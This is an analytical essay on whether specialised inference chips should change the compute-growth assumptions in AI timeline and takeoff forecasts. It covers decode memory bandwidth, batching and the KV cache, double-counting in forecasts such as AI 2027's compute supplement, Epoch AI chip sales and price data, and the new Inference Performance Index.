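# Whether Specialised Inference Chips Change the Compute Growth That AI Timelines Should Assume

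## Compute forecasts and the work inference asks of a chip

A specialised inference chip is a processor designed mainly to run trained AI models. Training computes a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Inference applies those weights to a new input, such as a customer's question. Laboratories also run inference as part of training. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, the model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and generating each one is inference.

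Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend on assumptions about how much computing power, or compute, AI developers will have each year. If inference chips make compute cheaper than forecasters assumed, the forecasts would need to change. But forecasters may already have accounted for these chips, or the chips may lower the cost of work that has little effect on when advanced AI arrives. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how compute enters a forecast and what a chip does when it runs a model.

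### How compute enters a forecast

The method is decades old. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and predicted human-level AI on that basis, according to the history in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), which describes a more recent forecasting model. Ajeya Cotra's report of 2020 asked instead how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and allowed for algorithms that improve over time. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's work and wrote the compute part as a single product. For the largest training run at a given date:

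*effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent*

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The last two terms together give physical compute, the number of operations the money buys. "Software" stands for the quality of the algorithms. If a better training method reaches the same result with half the operations, software has doubled. The terms multiply, so in a hypothetical year when spending doubles, FLOP per dollar rises by 30% and algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows 5.2-fold.

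A new kind of chip would affect the middle term, which analysts usually track as performance per dollar, the computing speed (in FLOP per second) that a dollar of hardware buys at a stated numerical precision. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

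Spending can buy only as many chips as factories make, so forecasters also estimate compute from supply, multiplying the number of chips shipped by the speed of each. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, meaning hardware with the same peak arithmetic speed as one H100. The spending and supply estimates describe the same machines, so multiplying one by the other would double-count them. If budgets grow faster than chip output, buyers bid up chip prices, which lowers performance per dollar. Epoch AI notes that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get, which is a reason to watch supply closely.

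Either count gives a compute trajectory, which is the capacity available to AI developers over time. A forecaster still has to decide how much of that capacity goes into training. Davidson's model uses an explicit fraction, so spending on the largest training run is roughly global spending on compute times the share that goes to training.

Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to perform a fifth of them, or four factors of ten. His simplest calculation divides that gap by the yearly growth in effective compute, so at half a factor of ten a year, crossing it takes eight years. A single doubling of training compute on top of the trend would add 0.3 of a factor of ten. This would be a level shift, which shortens the wait by about seven months but leaves the later growth rate unchanged. If the growth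 rate itself rose from 0.5 to 0.6 factors of ten a year, the wait would shrink by sixteen months, and by more over a longer gap. The same improvement in a chip can produce either a level shift or faster growth, depending on whether designers can repeat it.

Those eight years are an estimate of how long takeoff lasts, which is different from a timeline. A timeline gives the date at which some capability arrives. Takeoff is the period of rapid growth in capabilities and their effects once AI can do much of its own research. Sources define its start and end differently. Davidson counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* models the timeline to an "Automated Coder", a system that can replace an AI project's whole coding staff, and then the takeoff from there to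 superintelligence. Slides on Davidson's framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, split takeoff into how fast AI improves and how fast its impact on the world grows.

Davidson's milestones require AI that is good enough to do the work and enough compute to run as many copies as the work needs. Training compute mostly affects the first condition, and inference compute the second. The distinction is less clear inside AI laboratories, where researchers spend compute on rollouts and on experiments that lead to better algorithms. Cheaper inference there could affect the "software" term, and therefore the timeline.

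### Prefill and decode

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of similar layers. They do inference in two phases that place very different demands on a chip.

In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the whole input, say 4,096 tokens of instructions and documents. It reads the first layer's weights from memory, applies them to all 4,096 tokens at once, and moves on to the next layer, so each weight fetched is used in thousands of operations. The chip also stores two sets of numbers for every token, its keys and values, in the KV cache for use in processing later tokens.

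Decode then produces the output one token at a time. For each token, the chip goes through every layer again, reading the weights as it did in prefill but applying them to a single token. It also reads the KV cache, because the new token depends on all the earlier ones, and then adds the new token's keys and values to the cache. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) describes the cache reads and weight reads as alternating layer by layer. The chip can't work on the tenth output token before the ninth exists, so decode lacks the parallelism of prefill.

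Engineers express the difference as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a task performs per byte it moves to or from memory. A chip's threshold is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can move per second). A task is compute-bound if its intensity is above the threshold, because arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs, and memory-bound if its intensity is below, because the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

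Most frontier models' dimensions are not public, so this example uses Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that is no longer near the frontier. It has 70 billion weights, each of which takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, so the weights fill 140 gigabytes. The example chip is the Rubin GPU, the processor in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems. Its published specification lists 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory chips beside the processor), a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second and a peak of 4 quadrillion operations a second at 16 bits. Dividing the peak by the bandwidth gives a threshold of about 208 operations per byte.

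Each token needs roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Decoding for one user therefore performs 140 billion operations while reading 140 billion bytes, or one operation per byte, about 1/200 of the threshold. A prefill of 4,096 tokens reads the same weights once and performs about 4,096 operations per byte, roughly 20 times the threshold. These figures leave out the attention step, which combines information across tokens, and the contrast is smaller in other settings. For the model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) puts the bytes needed per operation in decode at roughly 100 times those in prefill.

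Prefill is usually compute-bound and decode memory-bound, but there are exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports that prefill becomes more memory-bound when the input is very short, because few tokens share each weight, and when it is very long, because the attention step grows with the square of the input length. Decode becomes more compute-bound when many users share the chip.

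### The bandwidth bound

If a chip must read a certain number of bytes for every decode step, it cannot take steps faster than its memory delivers those bytes:

*decode steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (weights read + KV cache read, per step)*

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) writes the same relation upside down, as a minimum time per step.

The cache term comes from a formula in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). At 16 bits per number, the cache's size in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2. The first 2 covers keys and values, and the last is the two bytes each number occupies. For Llama 3 70B, the cache is 1.3 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens. One decode step for one user therefore reads 141 gigabytes of weights and cache, and the Rubin GPU can take at most 136 steps a second. At 128,000 tokens, a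 length Patel and Singh include to show the scaling, the cache reaches 43 gigabytes and the ceiling drops to 105 steps a second. Storing weights and cache at 8 bits halves the bytes and doubles the ceiling, which is one reason developers have lowered precision.

At 136 steps a second, each step lasts 7.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic in a step would take 35 microseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling this chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory would double the number of H100-equivalents it counts as, but it would decode no faster for this user. The imbalance has grown. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

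Real systems run below the bound. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* measures the gap by dividing the theoretical minimum step time by the median of 30 measured steps; a result of 1 would mean the system had reached the full bandwidth on its specification sheet. The bound applies to steps, and a step can sometimes yield more than one token. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The weights read in each step can also be far less than the whole model. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights, though all the blocks have to stay in memory, and serving many users at once will use most of them.

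Developers split models over more chips so that each chip has less to read. This speeds up output only up to a point, because the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer, and that takes time however small the shares become. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the number of GPUs at which the reading and communication delays balance. With Llama 3 70B, the Rubin bandwidth and his assumption of about one microsecond per hop between GPUs, his simple short-context formula gives an optimum near eight GPUs and a ceiling of around 480 tokens a second. Adding more GPUs would slow each user's output. The figure is rough, since the hop time comes from older equipment, but when Erdil checked the formula for H100s, the result was within a factor of two of the fastest GPU-based service for the same model, which ran at about 150 tokens a second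 in 2024.

### Sharing a chip among users

Batching keeps a chip's arithmetic units from sitting idle by decoding for many users in the same step. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's current token. This is the main reason language models are affordable to serve.

In Erdil's simplest case, with short inputs and a negligible KV cache, adding users to a batch doesn't slow generation at first. Each step takes as long as reading the weights, until the batch is large enough that the arithmetic takes just as long. This happens at a batch size equal to the bytes per weight times the arithmetic speed, divided by twice the bandwidth. For the Rubin GPU at 16 bits, that is 208 users. Beyond that, adding users makes everyone wait longer, and the cost per token stops falling.

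The KV cache spoils this. Users share the weights, but each has a cache of their own, and the chip must read all of the caches at every step. Applying the bandwidth bound to Llama 3 70B on one Rubin GPU gives these ceilings:

| Users in the batch | Tokens of context each | Bytes read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 141 GB | 136 | 136 |
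| 16 | 4,096 | 161 GB | 119 | 1,900 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 226 GB | 85 | 5,440 |
| 100 | 4,096 | 274 GB | 70 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 128,000 | 269 GB | 71 | 214 |

The chip costs the same to run in every row, so the cost per token falls as total output rises. With 64 users, a token costs a fortieth of what it costs with one, but each user gets text 37% more slowly. The memory is full at around 110 users, well short of the 208 needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) finds the same tradeoff across several models, where larger batches raise arithmetic intensity and use the chip better but require more memory. In the last row, which applies to long documents and long chains of reasoning, three users fill the memory and a token costs more than thirty times what it does in the row above.

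Changing the model, as well as the hardware, can ease the cache's memory demands. Llama 3 70B has a small cache because groups of its attention heads share one set of keys and values. GPT-3, an older model whose heads don't share them, would need a 19-gigabyte cache at 4,096 tokens by Patel and Singh's count.

The price of inference on a given chip depends on how fast the provider chooses to serve each user, since faster service costs more. The right speed depends on the use. Ma and Patterson note that offline work doesn't need low latency, while a person at a screen expects an answer within seconds. Any claim that one chip is some number of times better than another therefore has to state the speed per user at which the comparison holds.

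### The families of hardware

GPUs are programmable processors with a large amount of HBM, and they handle training, prefill and decode. Some companies design custom accelerators for AI arithmetic, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and use them for both training and inference. An SRAM-based chip, such as Groq's LPU, keeps the weights in memory built into the processor itself. This memory is very fast but so small that a large model has to be spread over many chips. A wafer-scale chip takes up a whole silicon wafer instead of a small rectangle cut from one. The WSE-3 from Cerebras has about half the memory of an H100 and, by Stratechery's figures, 6,000 times the bandwidth. A hardwired chip has one model's weights built into its circuits at the factory, so it never has to fetch them, but it cannot run a different model.

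These chips differ a good deal in flexibility, which matters for a compute trajectory. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to serve its customers. Stratechery points out that those GPUs were previously used for training. A forecaster can count a GPU once, whichever use its owner later chooses, but a chip with wired-in weights can't be reassigned in this way.

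An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is any chip designed for one class of work, though press coverage often uses the term to mean an inference chip. For TPUs and Trainium, that class includes training. Google's Gemini models run on TPUs. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference.

Three months later Google announced two chips in one generation, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives specifications that suit decode, with the 8i having 20% less peak arithmetic speed than the 8t and 32% more memory bandwidth. But Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, Vahdat, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads". The 8i counts as a specialised inference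 chip because Google designed it for inference, but its owner could still train on it, so sales figures alone don't show how the chips are used. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled the computing capacity of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is fast growth in ASICs, but how much of it is growth in inference chips depends on which TPU models were shipped.

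## The view that existing forecasts already include specialised chips

AI hardware was becoming more specialised long before Google split its TPU line in two. Epoch AI classes Nvidia's GPUs as specialised AI chips, alongside the TPU and Trainium, and notes that the name "GPU" is the only remaining sign of their origins as graphics chips. On this view, a forecast that extrapolates from these chips' past improvement already includes gains from specialisation, so adding a further gain for inference chips counts the same improvement twice.

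### The double-counting argument

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. A forecaster who extends that trend for three years expects a dollar to buy 3.3 times as much computing. Suppose a company then announces an inference chip, due within those three years, that will do three times as much per dollar as today's chips. The forecast already includes gains from new chips, since they are how the trend continues, so multiplying the two figures to get a tenfold gain would count those gains twice. If buyers filled their data centres with the new chip, they would get a threefold gain, slightly less than the forecast had assumed. The announcement would justify a higher forecast only if the chip beat the trend for its date, and then only by the excess.

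The same reasoning applies to other baselines. A forecast of total capacity starts from the chips that manufacturers have shipped, including TPUs. A forecast of token prices (what providers charge for a given amount of text) covers even more, because a provider that saves money on any kind of chip can lower its prices.

A forecaster could avoid the problem by holding hardware constant and adding each new chip as it appears, but the forecast would be far too low. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, and Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which also works out to growth of about 49% a year over nine years. During that time, Nvidia added circuits that do only matrix multiplication and support for 8-bit and then 4-bit number formats. A forecaster in 2016 could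 have extrapolated the trend without foreseeing those changes.

Human engineers produced nearly all past hardware gains, on budgets that grew at a certain pace. If AI systems take over much of chip design, hardware could improve faster than the historical trend, and a forecaster can add that acceleration without counting anything twice. The baseline therefore includes inference chips that people design on an ordinary budget, but not chips that exist only because AI made them cheap to design.

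A stronger version of the argument is that designers will need inference chips just to stay on the trend, because the older sources of improvement are getting harder to exploit. In that case, a forecaster who expected no further specialisation would have to lower the forecast.

### How earlier models treated hardware

Cotra's 2020 report projected a single curve for the price of computation, with FLOP per dollar doubling about every two and a half years, or growing 32% a year. A new chip design matters to that forecast only if it moves the average price off the curve. Epoch AI estimates that prices have fallen faster than Cotra assumed, so a forecast that still used her curve would need revising upward. That revision would cover all hardware progress, including inference chips, so adding them afterwards would count them twice.

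Davidson's 2023 model made hardware progress depend on research effort. More research yields more FLOP per dollar, at a rate he estimated from history, and chips improve faster as AI systems take over more of the research. The model therefore includes both ordinary and AI-driven progress, so adding even AI-designed chips to it would count them twice.

The AI Futures Model takes the growth of compute as an input, so inference chips affect its results through the compute projection that users enter. Its developer, the AI Futures Project, also published the AI 2027 scenario and its compute forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws on the AI 2027 figures and on the group's forthcoming work. It projects compute growth slowing from a historical 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography,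 which prints the finest features on chips.

Europe 2031 measures the world's stock of compute in gigawatts of power, rising from about 30 at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031. The double-counting argument doesn't work for a forecast in that unit, because a gigawatt of chips in 2031 should do much more computing than a gigawatt of today's chips. Anyone converting power into computation has to add that efficiency gain, including any part that comes from specialisation.

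### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to AI 2027, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. It assumed that chip production would rise 1.65-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.35-fold, for combined growth of about 2.25-fold a year. That is close to the past rate for Nvidia, the largest supplier. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in existence grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019.

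The production figure depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one module. Dean expected manufacturers to double their capacity for both every year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer modules and taller memory stacks are harder to make. He didn't expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. After 2027, he expected wafer supply to limit production growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

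To estimate efficiency gains, Dean compared Nvidia's H100 with the R200, the Rubin chip he expected to be standard by 2027. He projected that the R200 would do 16-bit arithmetic six times as fast as the H100, using about 2.4 times the silicon area. His production figures already count chips in H100-sized pieces of silicon, so using the full factor of six would have counted the extra area twice. Dividing six by 2.4 leaves a 2.5-fold gain over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year. Nvidia's published 16-bit peak for the Rubin GPU is 4 quadrillion operations a second, so the gain before adjusting for area was fourfold rather than sixfold. The gain can differ at 8 or 4 bits, because recent generations devote more of their circuitry to low-precision arithmetic.

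Dean's forecast includes inference chips as an adjustment for 2027. On the baseline trend, the average chip made that year would have 2.2 times the H100's performance per unit of area. Dean raised this by about 9%, to 2.4, mostly because he expected AI companies to automate chip design and produce a wave of inference chips. He kept the increase small because he thought that further efficiency gains were getting harder to find and that AI companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

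The 9% is hard to reconcile with the inference chip Dean describes later in the same forecast. That chip has sixty times the H100's area and a hundred times its arithmetic performance, or 1.7 H100-equivalents for each H100's worth of silicon, so adding such chips to the mix would pull the average below 2.4. Its main strength is memory bandwidth. It has the bandwidth of 200 H100s at a total cost of ownership of $600,000, or $3,000 per H100's worth of bandwidth, compared with about $19,000 for the Nvidia R200 Ultra in Dean's table. His forecast therefore already includes a sixfold cut in the price of the resource that limits decode, and the scenario's leading company uses the chip to run most of its AI researchers. The world total of H100-equivalents, which other forecasters are most likely to borrow, reflects very little of this.

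### Projected and counted stock

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts and analyst reports, so we can use its figures to check the projection. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed at 8 bits, while Dean multiplied speed by the number of bits, but this difference matters little for most chips. The "counted" columns below are sums of the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents.

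| Year | Projected production | Counted sales | Projected stock at year's end | Counted stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | 11.2 (incomplete) | 18 | 18.1 (incomplete) |
| 2026 | 25 | no full-year count | 40 | no full-year count |

The early gap exists partly because the count begins in 2022 and leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei until 2024. The 2025 figures look almost identical, but the count includes only the first weeks of Nvidia's last quarter. In its later work on prices, Epoch AI estimated Blackwell spending in that quarter at about $47.5 billion, compared with $11.3 billion in the January table. At the same unit prices, the difference would buy about 2 million more H100-equivalents and bring the 2025 stock to a little over 20 million.

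The stock is probably moving further ahead of AI 2027's figures in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock will end the year somewhat above 50 million, compared with the 40 million in AI 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

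Custom chips' share of new compute doesn't seem to have risen, which makes it less likely that leaving them out explains a forecast that comes out too low. In the third quarter of 2025, TPUs made up about 0.8 million of the 3.9 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table, or 20%. A year later, Epoch AI estimates, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the capacity of 2 million H100s. That capacity is 2.5 times the figure for a year before, and the whole market grew at about the same rate. The doubling from the second quarter to the third looks large mainly because the second quarter was only modestly above its level a year earlier.

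Google's and Amazon's custom chips account for about 28% of the capacity in the January table, and Nvidia's chips for about 63%. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. A forecast that extrapolates total capacity from these numbers therefore already includes a large amount of custom silicon in its baseline.

Chips designed mainly for inference are a much smaller part of the sales record. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i and started shipping OpenAI's first chip in the quarter it reported in September 2026. Broadcom's chief executive claimed that the 8i matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU, though he was describing his own company's product. The sales record up to 2025 includes none of these 8i shipments, so the trend can reflect them only as a continuation of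 earlier improvements.

### What is in the performance-per-dollar trend

Epoch AI estimates performance per dollar by dividing the total peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. The series covers 24 chips, including Amazon's Trainium2 and six versions of Google's TPU.

 

The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over three years, that interval implies a gain of between 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold. This range is far wider than the 9% in AI 2027, so an adjustment of that size would fall well within the uncertainty about ordinary progress.

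The growth is also uneven. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The twelve quarters of data contain one big generational change, and the average growth rate depends heavily on how often such changes happen.

Custom chips contributed little to the growth. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, the average for all chips rose about 2.5-fold. In the same data, the average for Nvidia's main lines, excluding versions made for China, rose about 2.8-fold. TPUs and Trainium raised the level of the overall average, but most of its growth came from Nvidia's new generations.

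The double-counting argument has a gap, because the trend reflects a market in which most spending goes to Nvidia. A large shift towards custom chips would push average performance per dollar above the trend. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance. If their share of spending rose to 30% at the same prices, average performance per dollar would rise by about a third. That would be a one-time gain equal to eight or nine months of growth at the trend rate.

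Epoch AI also has no figures for Groq, Cerebras, Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA, so a forecaster could add those chips to the series without counting them twice. The addition would be small for now because, according to Epoch AI, the five companies in the sales database account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

### Nvidia's margin

Comparing chips by cost per H100-equivalent helps show how much of a custom chip's price advantage comes from its design. The prices behind Epoch AI's sales table give the following costs, measured at 8 bits.

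| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | $6,022 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,059 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,737 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

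The TPU v7 looks almost three times as cost-effective as the B200, but the two prices cover different things. The B200's price includes Nvidia's profit as well as the cost of making the chip. For TPUs and Trainium, Epoch AI uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, and says this makes the chips look more cost-effective than they would at the price an outside buyer would pay.

The B200 would match the TPU's $5,000 per H100-equivalent if Nvidia sold it for about a third of its price. If the B200 costs a third of its price or less to produce, Nvidia's margin explains the whole gap, rather than the TPU's design. This is plausible because Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has been above 70% in recent fiscal years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, because its margin also pays for chip design and software, while Google's procurement price leaves out its own spending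 on both.

Eliminating a supplier's margin lowers a buyer's costs only once. Moving from a $14,600 unit of compute to a $5,000 one cuts the cost by about two-thirds in the year of the switch, but further savings depend on new TPUs costing less to make for the same performance. On these figures, the v7 costs slightly more per H100-equivalent than the v6e did. A forecaster who extrapolated the two-thirds fall to later years would be badly wrong.

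Some of the saving may reach companies that never buy a TPU. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, claims that customers gain from TPUs "even before turning one on", probably because a customer with a credible alternative can bargain with Nvidia for a lower price. Google can also add a margin when it sells TPUs to others. SemiAnalysis reported demand from Anthropic for at least a million TPUs, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU prices as outside sales begin.

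Existing forecasts include some of this effect too. Dean estimated that Google spent about $22,000 on AI servers for each H100-equivalent it gained in 2024, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000. He attributed the difference to the TPU. He also expected growth in the leading company's compute spending to slow as in-house chips became more competitive.

Lower margins don't necessarily mean more compute. When factories are already selling every chip they can make, a price cut moves money from Nvidia to its customers and leaves the number of chips unchanged. The cut raises performance per dollar, but a forecast based on chip production shouldn't change unless the customers' savings pay for new factories.

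### Splitting the fall in token prices

Token prices have fallen much faster than hardware prices. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Hardware, algorithms and profit margins all contribute to this fall, so anyone who extrapolates the overall trend has already included all three.

In 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT tried to isolate the effect of algorithmic progress. To limit the effect of profit margins, they used the lowest price offered for each open model. Any provider can run these models, so competition should keep that price close to cost. To exclude hardware progress, they used mid-2025 prices for both old and new models, reasoning that providers were running all of them on current hardware.

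Gundlach and colleagues estimated the trend in two ways. First, they sorted models into bands by their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and tracked the cheapest model in each band. Prices fell 7-fold to 28-fold a year, averaging about 12-fold. They then ran a regression on all open models in the middle of the score range, which gave a fall of about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. They settled on 3-fold to 10-fold a year for algorithmic progress and attributed much of the steeper fall in the wider market to competition. Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, and the same limit applies to the saving on Nvidia's margin.

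The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that the price of inference falls tenfold a year. If hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, in line with the growth in performance per dollar, and algorithms contribute a factor of 4, then margins and everything else contribute a factor of about 1.7. This split is rough and shows only the relative sizes, because the three estimates cover different periods and models. If prices fall tenfold a year, an inference chip that tripled performance per dollar would match less than six months of the total fall.

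The parts are also hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues count lower-precision arithmetic as an algorithmic gain, but its full benefit requires chips with circuits for it, and those circuits also raise the hardware figure. Multiplying their estimate by a hardware trend may therefore count some of the gain twice. Providers also use different hardware. Gundlach and colleagues name Cerebras among the providers that charge less than the models' own developers, so token prices already reflect some wafer-scale inference chips that are missing from the sales data.

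A commenter on Gundlach and colleagues' work questioned whether the lowest price tracks cost, and they agreed that many providers probably set prices for fast service. They also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Models generate output during decode, the memory-bound phase that many inference chips target, and reinforcement learning uses a great deal of decode. A forecaster who applies the blended price trend to reinforcement learning rollouts will probably overestimate how quickly they are getting cheaper, even before adding any further savings from new chips.

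## The view that standard measures understate the growth of inference capacity

The double-counting argument holds only if the baseline measures what inference needs. Most of the forecasts and sales records described so far count H100-equivalents, which are units of peak arithmetic speed. Decode speed usually depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so if the stock of H100-equivalents doubled, the capacity to run models could grow by much more, or by less. A forecaster could therefore estimate chip sales accurately and still misjudge how much inference the chips can do.

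Standard measures could either understate or overstate the growth of inference capacity. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that low-precision arithmetic speed rose at least 56-fold from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin GPU, while memory bandwidth rose 11-fold. On those figures, counting arithmetic would overstate the growth of inference. Totals for the whole market suggest an understatement instead. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while its series for shipped memory bandwidth shows growth of 4.1-fold a year. The two series may cover different periods, and neither measures inference directly.

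### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Li of Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once on agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, such as writing and testing code. Each request in the modelled workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache, and the chip processes about 1,000 new tokens. The score depends on the size and bandwidth of the memory, the speed of the links between chips, and support for low-precision arithmetic, as well as arithmetic speed. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

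Such long contexts use a lot of memory. For Llama 3 70B at 16-bit precision, the cache for one 262,000-token request would fill 86 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, enough for the model's weights and one such request but not two, however fast its arithmetic. Many newer models have smaller caches, so a chip can hold more requests, but memory still limits the number.

The choice of workload reflects how companies now use AI. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agentic sessions have come to dominate inference traffic since November 2025. In the coding sessions it releases as a benchmark, more than 95% of the context is already in the cache when a new step begins. In Li's workload, the share is higher, at 99.6%.

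In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold, while their total peak 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who assumed a fixed number of agents per H100-equivalent would have underestimated agentic capacity by 43% after a year, an error equal to about seven months of growth in 8-bit capacity.

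### Which chips account for the gap

Most of the growth came from Blackwell, the Nvidia GPU generation that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200). According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of agentic inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak arithmetic. The B300 and GB300 accounted for 47% of inference capacity, and the B200 and GB200 for 26%. Google's TPU v7, which is also used for training, provided about 14%. All other chips, including Hopper GPUs, older TPUs and any chips designed mainly for inference, provided the remaining 13%.

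These shares make a rough decomposition possible. The table below sets both totals to 1 in mid-2025.

| Chips | 8-bit arithmetic | Agentic inference capacity | Inference capacity per unit of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, mid-2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blackwell, mid-2026 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| All other chips, mid-2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| All chips, mid-2026 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Outside Blackwell, a unit of arithmetic provided slightly less inference capacity in 2026 than the average unit did in 2025, so Blackwell accounts for the whole gap. Li's finding is good evidence that H100-equivalents measure inference poorly, but it isn't evidence that specialised inference chips have raised the world's capacity.

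However, Nvidia built features into Blackwell that specifically help inference. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as fast. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 has only about twice the memory (288 gigabytes against 141) and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth (8 terabytes a second against 4.8).

Much of the remainder probably comes from how Nvidia connects the chips. H200s usually come in servers of eight, while a GB300 rack links 72 GPUs closely enough for them to work on one copy of a model. Suppose the model has a trillion weights stored at 4 bits, or 500 gigabytes. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory between them, so loading the weights leaves 79 gigabytes per GPU for users' caches. The rack's 72 GPUs have about 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves 281 gigabytes per GPU, or 3.6 times as much.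 Each GPU in the rack would also have only 7 gigabytes of weights to read, instead of 63.

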